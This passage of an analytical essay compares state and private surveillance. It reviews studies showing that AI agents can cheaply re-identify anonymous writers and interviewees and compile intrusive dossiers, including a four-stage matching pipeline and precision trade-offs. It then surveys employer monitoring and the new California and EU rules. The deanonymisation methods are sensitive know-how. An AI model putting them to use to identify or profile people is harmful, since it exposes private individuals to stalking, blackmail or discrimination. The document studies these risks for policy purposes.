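This argument is weaker for ordinary cases. Feldstein treats Xinjiang as extreme and finds that AI surveillance has often disappointed the governments that bought it. Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, yet total crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. Feldstein's interviewees in the Philippines called their government's Chinese systems largely "security theater". Abuse is more likely where political freedoms are already weak, which is a reason to worry much more about some governments than others, and perhaps more about a private investigator than about the police in a country with strong courts.

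States can also compel disclosure. Section 702 forces companies to hand over the contents of messages, which no private group could lawfully demand. The advantage is much smaller for phone locations, since the FBI and a marketing firm can both buy them from brokers. But a government can combine what it buys with tax, border and police records that already carry names. ACLU and CDT (2026), a brief by two US civil-liberties organisations supporting Anthropic, discusses the breadth of government collection and the dangers of applying AI to it. Commercial brokers also merge data on a huge scale, but a file with six guesses at one person's age is much less useful to start from than a passport record.

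The argument that people can escape private watchers but not a state holds for only some private watchers. Someone can leave an employer, though with some hardship, or avoid a shop that uses face recognition. People cannot leave a data broker in the same way, because they rarely know which brokers hold their data and have no relationship with them to end. Citizens of a democracy can challenge state surveillance through elections, courts and legislators. When members of Congress objected to the ATF's phone-tracking contract, the agency cancelled it. A person tracked by a private buyer has no equivalent unless a regulator or journalist happens to discover the purchase.

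The large number of private watchers is by itself a weak reason to give them more weight in threat models, since a hundred companies that buy marketing scores may do less harm than one police unit. The number matters more for enforcement. A legislature can question a few dozen federal agencies about their contracts, but no regulator could do the same for every business, campaign and individual that might buy a file. Threat models that cover only large, identifiable watchers will tend to lead to safeguards designed for those watchers, such as contract clauses and inspectors.

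Private watchers in the United States face fewer constitutional limits than the government does, but other laws can restrict them. The FTC has punished companies for how they collected or used data, and European data protection law applies to companies as well as public bodies. The Pentagon dispute also suggests that limits on a government can be weaker than they look, since Amodei complained that the law permits too much. The American gap between public and private watchers is narrowest for bought data, where the government claims much the same freedom as anyone else.

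Companies cannot jail people, but private watchers can often do harm without any legal power. An employer can dismiss someone, and a landlord can turn down a tenant, without proving anything to a judge or disclosing what prompted the decision. Someone who exposes a person's private life needs only a place to publish. An AI developer also has direct control over its own business customers and almost none over a police force that uses another supplier's models, which gives it a practical reason to plan for private misuse even if state misuse would be worse.

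Some people reply that the distinction is artificial because private and state surveillance form one system. There is good evidence that private firms supply state surveillance. The immigration contractor Venntel got its data from apps through a chain of commercial firms, Clearview's software reached government agencies, and Rite Aid's staff called the police on people its cameras had flagged, sometimes wrongly. But private and state uses of surveillance overlap much less. Most brokers in California's registry report no sales to the public bodies it asks about, and an insurer does not need the state to raise a driver's premium.

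A ban on government purchases leaves the files with data brokers, where private customers can still buy them. HR 7901 also lets agencies continue to obtain data through compulsory legal process, so a government could still demand some of the records it could no longer buy. A limit on collecting or selling the data would reduce what both governments and private customers can get. It would also be harder to pass, because it threatens a large industry, whereas government purchases have attracted opposition from both parties. That may be a sound political reason to start with the state. But the claim that private data ends up in government hands is at least as good a reason to regulate the private market that supplies it as to concentrate on states, though people often use it to argue for the latter.

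## What does AI add to what a small private group can do?

A small group could single out one person in a file of phone locations long before language models existed. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) analyzed fifteen months of mobile-phone records for one and a half million people. The records located each person only to the nearest antenna and hour, yet four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

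Some researchers replied that this would not hold in a much larger file, where more people have similar movements. El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a file of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on three months of records for a million people. As they enlarged the sample, the share they could single out with four points fell slowly, to 98% at the full million. Using a model, they estimated 93% for 60 million people, though they could prove only that the share was at least 22%. When they tried El Emam's method on their own data, it predicted 30% in a case where the measured figure was about 70%, which is a good reason to discount the 1% estimate.

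Identifying a person from a trail of phone locations was often easy too, as the L'Echo reporters found, but identifying someone from other kinds of records was much harder. In 2008 the computer scientists Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm to match supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to outside information about a person.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the same job, with only plain-language instructions, to AI agents, which are language models that can run code or search the web and work through a task in many steps. Given two imprecise film ratings and 1,000 users to choose from, an agent running GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, against 56% to 60% for the 2008 method. One running Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97% of the time. The agents were not consistently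 better than the specialists' method, but people could use them without being specialists.

### Matching accounts by what people write

Most of what people leave online is ordinary writing, which the older methods could hardly use. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested how well language models can link anonymous accounts to people from their posts alone.

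Their first test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a description of each user and access to the web. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

For larger tests, they built a system with four stages. It summarises what each account reveals about its owner, shortlists the accounts with the most similar summaries, compares those closely, and scores its confidence in the match so that it can make no guess when confidence is low. They report the results as precision, the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of findable people it correctly finds. Requiring higher confidence before the system guesses raises precision and lowers recall.

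The researchers then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the system correctly matched 45% of the profiles, while an adaptation of the 2008 method matched 0.1%. The 45% is not exact, because the paper's analysis of pool size gives 33% for the same setting. Shortlisting by similarity alone matched 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the model's close comparison of candidates.

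The system matched far fewer people when their posts contained fewer distinctive details. A second dataset split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and some smaller ones, and the system tried to match the two halves using only opinions about films. At 99% precision, it matched 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of those who had mentioned a single film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A third dataset split Reddit users' histories into two periods with a year between them. The system matched about a third of these users among 10,000 candidates at 99% precision.

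A bigger pool of candidates makes the task harder, but by less than one might expect. On the Hacker News data, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) found in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* that such projections can be far too high or far too low. In their example, a method is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, but their model predicts only 21% among 10,000. The Hacker News figures declined steadily over the measured range, so the projection to a million seems a reasonable rough guide. The projection to 100 million is for a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested, and I would give it very little weight.

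The larger difficulty is that the researchers could be certain who wrote what only for people who had revealed their identity or for accounts the researchers had split themselves. People who link their own LinkedIn page probably give away more than people who are trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts do. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real use, because a system that can abstain when uncertain should not guess more wildly about strangers. That is plausible but untested, since nobody can check guesses about people who have stayed anonymous.

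By November 2026, a model could sometimes identify an anonymous writer without searching the web. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. The paper reports that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews, never made public, from a 2020 machine-learning conference. A Chinese press report on the work, *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), lists the other models' scores, which range from 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 49% for Claude Opus 5.5.

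The reviewers were researchers, many of whom presumably have a lot of signed writing online, and accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in the model's training data. Someone who has rarely posted is much safer from this method. But less than two years earlier, Rocher and colleagues listed writing style among the clues that had not worked in large populations. That no longer seems true for people who publish a lot.

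### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some identifying details removed, in which an AI asked professionals about their use of AI. The professionals included 125 scientists, whom the AI asked to describe a recent research project. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work, and then had an agent search for the publications. It found the right one for six of the scientists. A few were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee, while the others narrowed the search to a paper's authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

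With no answer key, Li checked the matches by hand. The agent had rated seven as very high confidence. Li compared the methods, timelines, team composition and technical vocabulary in each interview with those in the publication, and rejected one match because the project seemed not to be published yet.

Li told Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data, at least temporarily, and asking participants for fresh consent. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been warned not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity, and it called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no other action by 8 January. The reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise about the data, but it doesn't show that participants understood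 how little a stranger would need to identify them.

Lermen and colleagues, Ko and colleagues, and Wen and Li (2026, *AgentDoxx*) also ran agents on the same interviews.

| Study | Interviews | Matches accepted | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | Read each interview against the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9, out of 11 claimed | Compared each interview with the person's academic profile |
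| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | Required several clues plus outside evidence |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Required the same name in at least three of four runs |

All four results show that agents can identify some participants, though nobody knows how far the sets of names overlap. Ko and colleagues could not compare their six with Li's because neither team disclosed identities. The 43 names are 3.4% of all interviewees, a much lower rate than the early studies found among scientists. Scientists are easy to find through their publications, and people in ordinary jobs leave fewer such records.

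Wen and Li's check also differs from the others because it tests whether repeated runs produce the same name. Their first pass named 61 individuals with high confidence, and re-running 60 cases in which the agent had found only the dataset itself added 11 more. The check cut these 72 to 42, and a second approach added one more. It removes guesses that change from run to run, but a mistake the model makes every time would pass.

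Real interviews have no answer key, so Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial ones from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They then asked 15 combinations of model and settings to name the person behind each interview. The best five were right 47% to 48% of the time, and two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Counting only confident answers, the average combination identified 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors, who share their credits with large casts.

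Masking names, the usual remedy, did not help much. In a sample of 143 interviews where at least one system had already identified the interviewee, at least one could still identify 85% of them after automatic masking. A job description combined with a project and a date can identify someone without a name. All these people had put personal details online, so the results do not give a rate for the general public.

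### A dossier for about $100

Many private watchers already have a name and want to know everything else about the person, whereas the studies above start with an anonymous record and look for a name. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 1 December 2026) tested this kind of profiling on consenting volunteers. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the February study. Their agent used only sources that anyone can consult online. It matched professional investigators in answering intrusive questions about the volunteers' family, relationships and whereabouts, at one-eighteenth of the cost.

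爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, gives the amounts as $16 and nearly $300. It also describes a second test, in which the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 people, averaging 12,800 words and costing about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read their whole dossier rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. One dossier revealed an affair that the volunteer had thought well hidden, and another included a home address that its subject believed was not online.

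The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to produce the same dossier. Most of them are not investigators, so this is a guess, and people who volunteer for such a study may have an unusually large presence online. But the comparison with professionals supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on the volunteers' guesses.

None of these experiments gave an agent a bought file of phone locations. The closest was a test by Ko and colleagues that used invented tables of ten records each, some of which included times and places. When the researchers asked only for an ordinary business analysis of two tables, Claude 4.5 worked out which person appeared in both in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. A group may therefore get people's names without asking for them.

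### Why cheap labour matters most to those who had none

Schneier points out that the cost of labour used to limit mass spying. AI removes that cost for governments as much as for anyone else, but it helps an agency that already employs analysts in different ways than it helps a group that employs none.

Take a campaign group that wants dossiers on 200 people who run a rival organisation. At 30 hours each, that is 6,000 hours of work, or about three years for one full-time employee. Few small groups could pay for that, so in practice they did not do it. At $100 each, the dossiers cost $20,000, and the work might take days. An intelligence agency with 500 analysts could have done the original 6,000 hours in a day and a half, if it had thought the 200 people worth the trouble. For the agency, AI makes a possible task cheaper, whereas for the group it makes an impractical task possible. (The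 200 people and the 500 analysts are made up for illustration.)

Compiling files on 200 private citizens used to require recruiting skilled people who were willing to do it, and any of them might refuse, do it badly or tell a journalist. Besides saving money, an AI agent removes most of that risk, although the company that runs the model may notice the work or refuse it.

AI adds most for groups with a list of dozens or hundreds of names. It makes someone obsessed with a single person faster and more skilled, but cost was never much of a barrier for them, since an angry former partner will happily spend 30 unpaid hours searching. Very long lists still favour governments, because dossiers on a million people would cost $100 million, which some governments could afford and almost no campaign group could. Paleka and colleagues put governments first when they warn of the power that AI gives over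 individuals' speech and privacy. But because AI makes the labour cheaper, a threat model based on who could afford to investigate people in 2020 now leaves out many small groups.

### Ten wrong phones for every right one

Easier searching also produces more mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a group wants to find one person's phone in a purchased file of a million devices. Its rule, such as having been near four known places on certain days, always matches the right phone but also wrongly matches one device in 100,000. Across a million devices, that gives about ten wrong matches and one right one, so a phone picked at random from the matches would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

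Gaps in bought data make this worse. If the file has only a one-in-five chance of containing the person's phone, the rule still returns about ten devices, and four times out of five they all belong to strangers. The group cannot tell from the list whether the person's phone is on it. A group looking for 50 people would collect about 500 wrong phones and at most 50 right ones.

A system that gives one best guess, or none, avoids some of this but has a similar weakness. Lermen and colleagues express its precision as a formula:

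precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match, meaning that the owner is among the candidates. Of those accounts, the system matches a share T correctly and a share M to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a true match for which the system names somebody anyway. Suppose, again for illustration, that T is 50% and that M and F are both 2%. If every account has a true match, 96% of the system's guesses are right. If only one account in 100 has a true match, 20% of the same system's guesses are right.

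A more cautious setting can restore precision. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their system could still find 9% of the true matches at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. To achieve this, the system would have to name a wrong person for no more than about one in a million accounts without a match. Their test included only 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure so low a rate. The estimate may be correct, but it is too uncertain for a private group to rely on.

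A group that doesn't know the correct answers cannot measure its own error rate, so it has to rely on the model's stated confidence. Wen and Li found that this often works well. Across their six strongest systems, keeping only the confident answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But with another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers marked "very high" were right 97% of the time and those marked "high" only 44%. A user who had learned from a different model to trust "high" answers would be wrong more often than not with Gemini. Some mistakes are also hard to spot, because when a system had the right person in its search results but chose someone else, it usually named a specific, real-sounding individual.

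Checking matches has become easier too, since a group can run the agent several times or have a second model review each match. Whether it does so depends on the consequences of a mistake. Police who arrest the wrong person may have to justify the arrest to a judge. A campaign group that publishes a wrong name risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, so it has some reason to be careful. A blackmailer who threatens all eleven phone owners needs only one of them to be the right person. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a wrong match loses very little, and neither of them is likely to discover the mistake.

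## How far do employers monitor workers, and which rules bind them?

Employers rarely have to work out whose record they are looking at, because staff log in, swipe badges and start shifts under their own names. Employers are also easier to study than most private watchers, since researchers can survey both the managers who use the software and the workers subject to it. Managers and workers give very different figures, mostly because the surveys count different things.

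### What managers and workers report

The highest figures come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the results. The survey covered 15 uses of algorithmic management, meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. These included allocating shifts, recording working time, tracking location, analysing the content or tone of calls and emails, and ranking staff on a leaderboard. In the US, 90% of managers worked for a firm that used at least one of the 15, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

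American firms also used more of the tools, with more than three-quarters of US managers reporting at least ten of the 15. In the four European countries, 67% of managers reported using a tool to monitor workers and 35% reported using one to evaluate them. Across all six countries, firms used software to reward good performance (23%) more often than to punish poor performance (14%).

Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, put their questions to workers. Between October 2024 and January 2025, interviewers for their survey, AIM-WORK, rang randomly generated mobile numbers and spoke to 70,316 people of working age in all 27 EU countries. They asked whether the employer used digital tools to monitor nine things, one at a time:

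- 37% of workers said yes for the number of hours worked, and 36% for entry, exit or movement, for example through swipe cards.
- 14% reported cameras that monitor workers' activities, and 14% monitoring of internet use.
- 12% reported monitoring of calls or emails, and 11% monitoring of keystrokes, screens or documents.
- About 8% reported tracking of a work vehicle, 7% monitoring of their social media profiles or public online activity, and 4% location sensors in the workplace.

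Monitoring varies widely by country. About half of workers in Romania, Malta and Bulgaria reported camera monitoring, compared with 5% in Germany. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that legal restrictions may explain some of the low German figures. Monitoring also varies by occupation, and 60% of heavy lorry drivers said their employer tracked their vehicle.

*Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) draws on a YouGov survey of 1,273 US workers in July 2024. Of these workers, 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring some or all of the time. Cameras were more common (45%) than productivity tracking (37%) or location tracking (27%). Rates hardly varied with pay or education, but 82% of Black workers and 73% of Hispanic workers reported monitoring, against 65% of White workers. Hertel-Fernandez attributes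 these differences to the industries and occupations in which they work. The figure was 88% in organisations with at least 1,000 workers and 43% in those with fewer than ten.

The American Job Quality Survey, which had a much larger sample, found a similar figure for productivity tracking. It interviewed 18,429 adults in early 2025 and asked employees how often their employer used technology to monitor their performance. About 42% said at least "a little", 40% said not at all, and 17% were not sure, according to Hertel-Fernandez's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026).

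### Why the figures differ, and how much of this is AI

Managers in the OECD survey described their firms, while workers in AIM-WORK described their own jobs. If a company with 1,000 employees uses software to plan the shifts of 50 of them, its managers would correctly report that the firm uses algorithmic management, and 95% of its workers would correctly report that software does not plan their shifts. The OECD's definition is also very broad, as the OECD notes, and includes tools that collect data about workers but do nothing further with it.

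The gap shrinks if we count workers the same way as managers, by whether they experience at least one form of digital monitoring or algorithmic management. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues classify 33% of EU workers as using digital tools without either, and another 6% as using no digital tools. The remaining workers, about 61%, experience at least one form, which is much closer to the 79% of European managers who report at least one tool.

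Some of the remaining gap probably comes from what workers can see. Only about half of the AIM-WORK respondents said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring, and a program that logs keystrokes is harder to notice than a camera on the ceiling. Hertel-Fernandez warns that some workers also assume they are under surveillance when they are not. These errors make it hard to compare workplaces. Unionised Americans reported monitoring more often than others (85% against 64%), either because their employers monitor more or because their contracts oblige employers to disclose it.

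Much of the monitoring these surveys count, such as time clocks and badge readers, only records events and does not need AI to recognise, link or infer anything. The OECD notes that algorithmic management tools "are not necessarily AI-powered", and none of the surveys reports what share of them are. The tools on the OECD's list most likely to use AI are those that analyse the tone of conversations or detect fatigue. European firms less often adopt tools that collect such personal data than tools that simply track time or tasks. In AIM-WORK, the monitoring of calls or emails that 12% reported could mean software that reads everything or a supervisor who occasionally listens in. EPRS (2025), a study for the European Parliament, adds that most current applications assist human managers and do not fully automate their decisions.

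The AI share has probably risen since workers answered these surveys in 2024 and early 2025, because software that processes language has improved a great deal. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth describes assistants that listen to call-centre conversations, track their tone and emotion, and suggest what the worker should say next, as well as cameras that check whether people at a computer are looking at the document they are supposed to be reading. Nobody has measured how common either is.

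### Effects on stress, injuries and output

On average, electronic monitoring seems to make work slightly more stressful without making people more productive. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in a meta-analysis and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. Monitoring therefore accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress. Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples in the same year and also found more stress and no gain in performance. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was open and less invasive.

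An average near zero can hide some kinds of monitoring that help workers and others that harm them, and the AIM-WORK data suggest this. Every type of monitoring has only a tiny correlation with stress, from 0.01 for time recording to 0.04 for cameras, sensors and vehicle tracking. But the 7% of workers whose employer both tracks their location and directs their work by software, many of them in mining, transport and logistics, report more stress and less autonomy. So do the 2% who experience every form of monitoring and algorithmic management. Office workers whose employer monitors their computer activity and scores their performance, about 9% of the total, do not seem noticeably worse off.

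Hertel-Fernandez found much larger differences in the United States. Among workers who said their employer tracked their productivity all the time, 46% said they worked faster than is healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those whose employer never tracked it. The constantly tracked workers were also more likely to feel anxious at work (53% against 41%) and to have been injured there in the past year (about 9% against 4%). The injury gap remained after adjustment for the kind of worker and workplace (9.6% against 5.2%).

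These are associations in a single survey, and the same people reported both the monitoring and the strain. Someone under pressure may notice monitoring more. The injury figures are especially uncertain because only 7% of the sample, about 90 people, had an injury. Injury rates at Amazon's US warehouses, which track productivity closely, are higher than at other warehouse companies, but investigators have struggled to show that the tracking is the cause. A labour agency in Washington state cited Amazon after concluding that its practices, including tracking, forced people to work at unsafe speeds, but a judge later cleared the company of those citations.

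In the American survey, 67% of workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring to stop them raising problems said they worked too fast, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. For monitoring used as discipline, the figures were 57% and 14%. There was no such link for monitoring that workers thought was meant to protect their safety or improve their performance. It is again uncertain whether the monitoring makes people work too fast, since a bad employer may both push people too hard and give them reasons to suspect its motives.

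Fewer studies look at trust. A Norwegian survey in a report by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, links algorithmic management to lower trust, heavier workloads and less job security. According to the report, these consequences are not inevitable and seem to depend on workplace conditions.

### Do security, safety and pay justify it?

Employers usually justify monitoring as a matter of security, safety or accurate pay, and the evidence for each is different.

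Some good field evidence supports monitoring for security. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag theft by staff. Identified theft fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because the same employees changed how they worked. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found very heavy camera monitoring in gambling and betting firms, where the risk of theft and fraud is an obvious explanation. A software company would need a different justification for logging its programmers' keystrokes.

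The best evidence on safety comes from hospitals. Staats and colleagues (2017) studied units in which electronic badges recorded whether staff cleaned their hands. Compliance rose while the system was running but fell below its original level when hospitals removed it, so the badges may have weakened staff's own habit of cleaning their hands. Both field studies found gains where the meta-analyses found none on average, perhaps because each employer was measuring one specific behaviour that mattered. Hertel-Fernandez gives other plausible examples of safety uses, such as location devices with panic buttons for hotel cleaners. But the American survey offers only weak support for the safety case. It found no link between safety monitoring and injuries, so monitoring seemed neither to cause harm nor to prevent it.

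The most common form of monitoring, recording working hours, fits the aim of paying workers accurately. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that employers must have a system for measuring each worker's daily hours, so some of the 37% in AIM-WORK reflects a legal requirement. These records can also help a worker who is owed overtime pay, if the worker can see them. None of these studies measured whether monitoring made pay more accurate.

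In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools improved the quality of their decisions, although they were judging their own work. Nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools also had at least one concern about them. The most common, raised by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

None of the three reasons covers the use of monitoring against unions. Surveys of union organisers found that employers used electronic surveillance in 14% of US union elections between 1999 and 2003 and in 32% between 2016 and 2021. Organisers have a stake in the findings, but they are also among the few people able to notice such surveillance.

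### Bought data about applicants and staff

All of this is first-party monitoring, apart from the 7% of EU workers whose employer looks at their social media, which is often public. None of the surveys reports how many employers buy data about applicants or staff, and the California registry does not collect information on brokers' sales to employers. Employment screening is an ordinary line of business for data brokers, so buying background checks is certainly common. How often employers buy more intrusive data, such as location histories or predictions about who is likely to resign, is unknown.

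Employers also supply payroll records to The Work Number, a database run by the credit bureau Equifax, where lenders and others pay to check people's jobs and incomes. Hertel-Fernandez recommends that Congress restrict employers' resale of the data they collect by monitoring workers.

The main US law on worker dossiers is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers reports that an outside firm compiles about a person's character, reputation or way of life for use in employment decisions. An employer must notify the person in writing and get their written permission before obtaining such a report. Before it turns someone down or dismisses them because of the report, it must normally give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The person can then dispute errors.

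It is unsettled whether newer products count as such reports. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that interprets the Act, published a circular saying that they often do. Its examples included productivity scores for current workers and predictions of who might join a union drive or quit their job. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act, so workers can still sue, but they can no longer point to the agency's reading of it. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold, a company whose AI scores candidates for large employers, alleging that the scores are reports under the Act and that the company had ignored the resulting duties.

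Even if read broadly, the Act applies only to reports from outside firms, so it does not cover an employer's own records. It probably also does not cover an employer that runs an AI agent itself to search the open web for an applicant's name. Such a search is now cheap, and the applicant may never learn about it.

### California's three laws

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed three laws on the monitoring and automated management of workers. According to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), he criticised President Trump for the lack of federal AI rules and said the state had to do more in their absence.

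| Law | What employers may not do | Start |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Discipline or dismiss an employee solely on the basis of an automated system | 1 July 2027 |
| AB 1883 | Use AI surveillance tools to infer emotions or collect neural data | 1 January 2027 |
| AB 1331 | Monitor employees in workplace bathrooms | 1 January 2027 |

All three cover public as well as private employers, and each allows a penalty of $500 per violation. Each exempts work on aircraft, defence, national security or space where the employer needs the tool to comply with a federal law or contract. Neither AB 1883 nor AB 1331 sets a start date, and GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) explains that most California laws without one take effect on the following 1 January.

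The rules in the text of CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) depend on how heavily an employer relies on the software. An employer can never rely solely on an automated system. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is wrong or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system, and describe the employee's own data if asked.

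An employer that uses the software only as one input among several avoids the review and the notice. Employers could easily use this as an excuse, but the law partly guards against that. If an enforcement case shows that an employer used an automated system in the decision, it must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

SB 947, which its sponsors presented as a law about "robo bosses", also covers data that employers buy. It defines employee data as information about an employee "regardless of how the information is collected, inferred, or obtained", so a broker's score that contributed to a dismissal should appear in the description. It also bars employers from using automated systems to infer protected characteristics, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers. That would cover software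 that looks for likely union organisers, though its use may be hard to discover.

SB 947 is narrower than its supporters first wanted. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, citing the burden of its notice requirements, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). Earlier drafts of SB 947 would have given workers a copy of their last 12 months of data and a right to sue. The final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It protects people who already have a job, but not applicants whom software rejects. State civil-rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 do impose anti-discrimination duties on employers that use automated tools, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

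AB 1883 was cut back even more in the legislature. According to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), the first draft would have restricted facial recognition and barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' religion, disability or veteran status. The two surviving bans stop employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise or predict emotional states, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The law does not prohibit tools that ensure safety, so cameras that detect a drowsy driver are probably still allowed.

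The law as signed restricts productivity monitoring and worksite access controls only when the tool infers emotions or collects neural data. Few employers probably collect neural data, so the emotion ban will matter more in the near future. In California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), an employers' group objected that the bill severely restrained both practices, which may have been a fair reading of an early draft.

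AB 1331 shrank in the same way. According to CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026), earlier versions covered other employee-only areas and gave workers the right to leave tracking devices behind when off duty. The final law covers bathrooms. Employees may leave devices outside, unless the law requires them to stay available during breaks. Employers may still record when someone enters and leaves, so they can work out how long that person spent in the bathroom. They may also require staff to carry a badge or personal alarm, as long as it has no built-in AI and does not record sound or video.

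### The European rules

The EU banned emotion recognition at work before California did. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that work only from written text. California's AB 1883 has no such limit. A program that reads staff emails for signs of anger would seem to break the California law but not the European ban, while call-centre software that scores a worker's tone of voice would break both.

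The Act's broader employment rules do not apply yet. It classes as high-risk the AI systems that employers use to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour or traits, and monitor and evaluate performance. Developers will have to manage the risks of these systems, document the systems and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee them and tell workers and their representatives before using them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, five months after SB 947 takes effect. Because the Act covers only AI, they will not apply to the simpler tools that account for much of the monitoring in the surveys.

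Separate rules cover people who find work through apps. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, bars delivery and ride-hailing platforms from processing data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, and from using personal data to predict union activity. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

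Ordinary data protection law already applies to every employer in the EU, and the best-known penalty under it did not involve AI. In December 2023 the French data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million. Amazon used records from workers' handheld scanners, which logged each task, to measure individual performance. One indicator flagged anyone who scanned an item within 1.25 seconds of the previous one, which might be a sign of carelessness. Others flagged gaps between scans, some as short as a minute. The regulator objected that workers might have to account for every brief pause, and that Amazon kept the data on each worker for 31 days.

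Amazon argued that it needed such systems for safety, quality and efficiency, and appealed. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reportedly cut the fine to €15 million. Even to roughly match the reduced fine, California would have to prove tens of thousands of violations at $500 each.

### What unions have negotiated

Unions can win limits on monitoring through their contracts, without waiting for legislation. In January and February 2025, Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members through YouGov and asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, their contract required the employer to do any of six things, such as notify workers before introducing electronic monitoring, limit the data it collects, or let workers correct that data. About 38% reported at least one such clause, and most of those had only one or two. The most common clause required notification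 (23%), followed by an explanation of how the employer will use the data (18%). The least common gave workers a right to correct the data (12%).

Another 42% did not know whether their contract had such a clause, so the true share could be much higher than 38%. About two-thirds of members who gave a definite answer reported a clause, but that figure probably overstates coverage, because people are more likely to remember a clause that exists than to be certain that none does. Members can also be mistaken, and their answers were not checked against the contracts.

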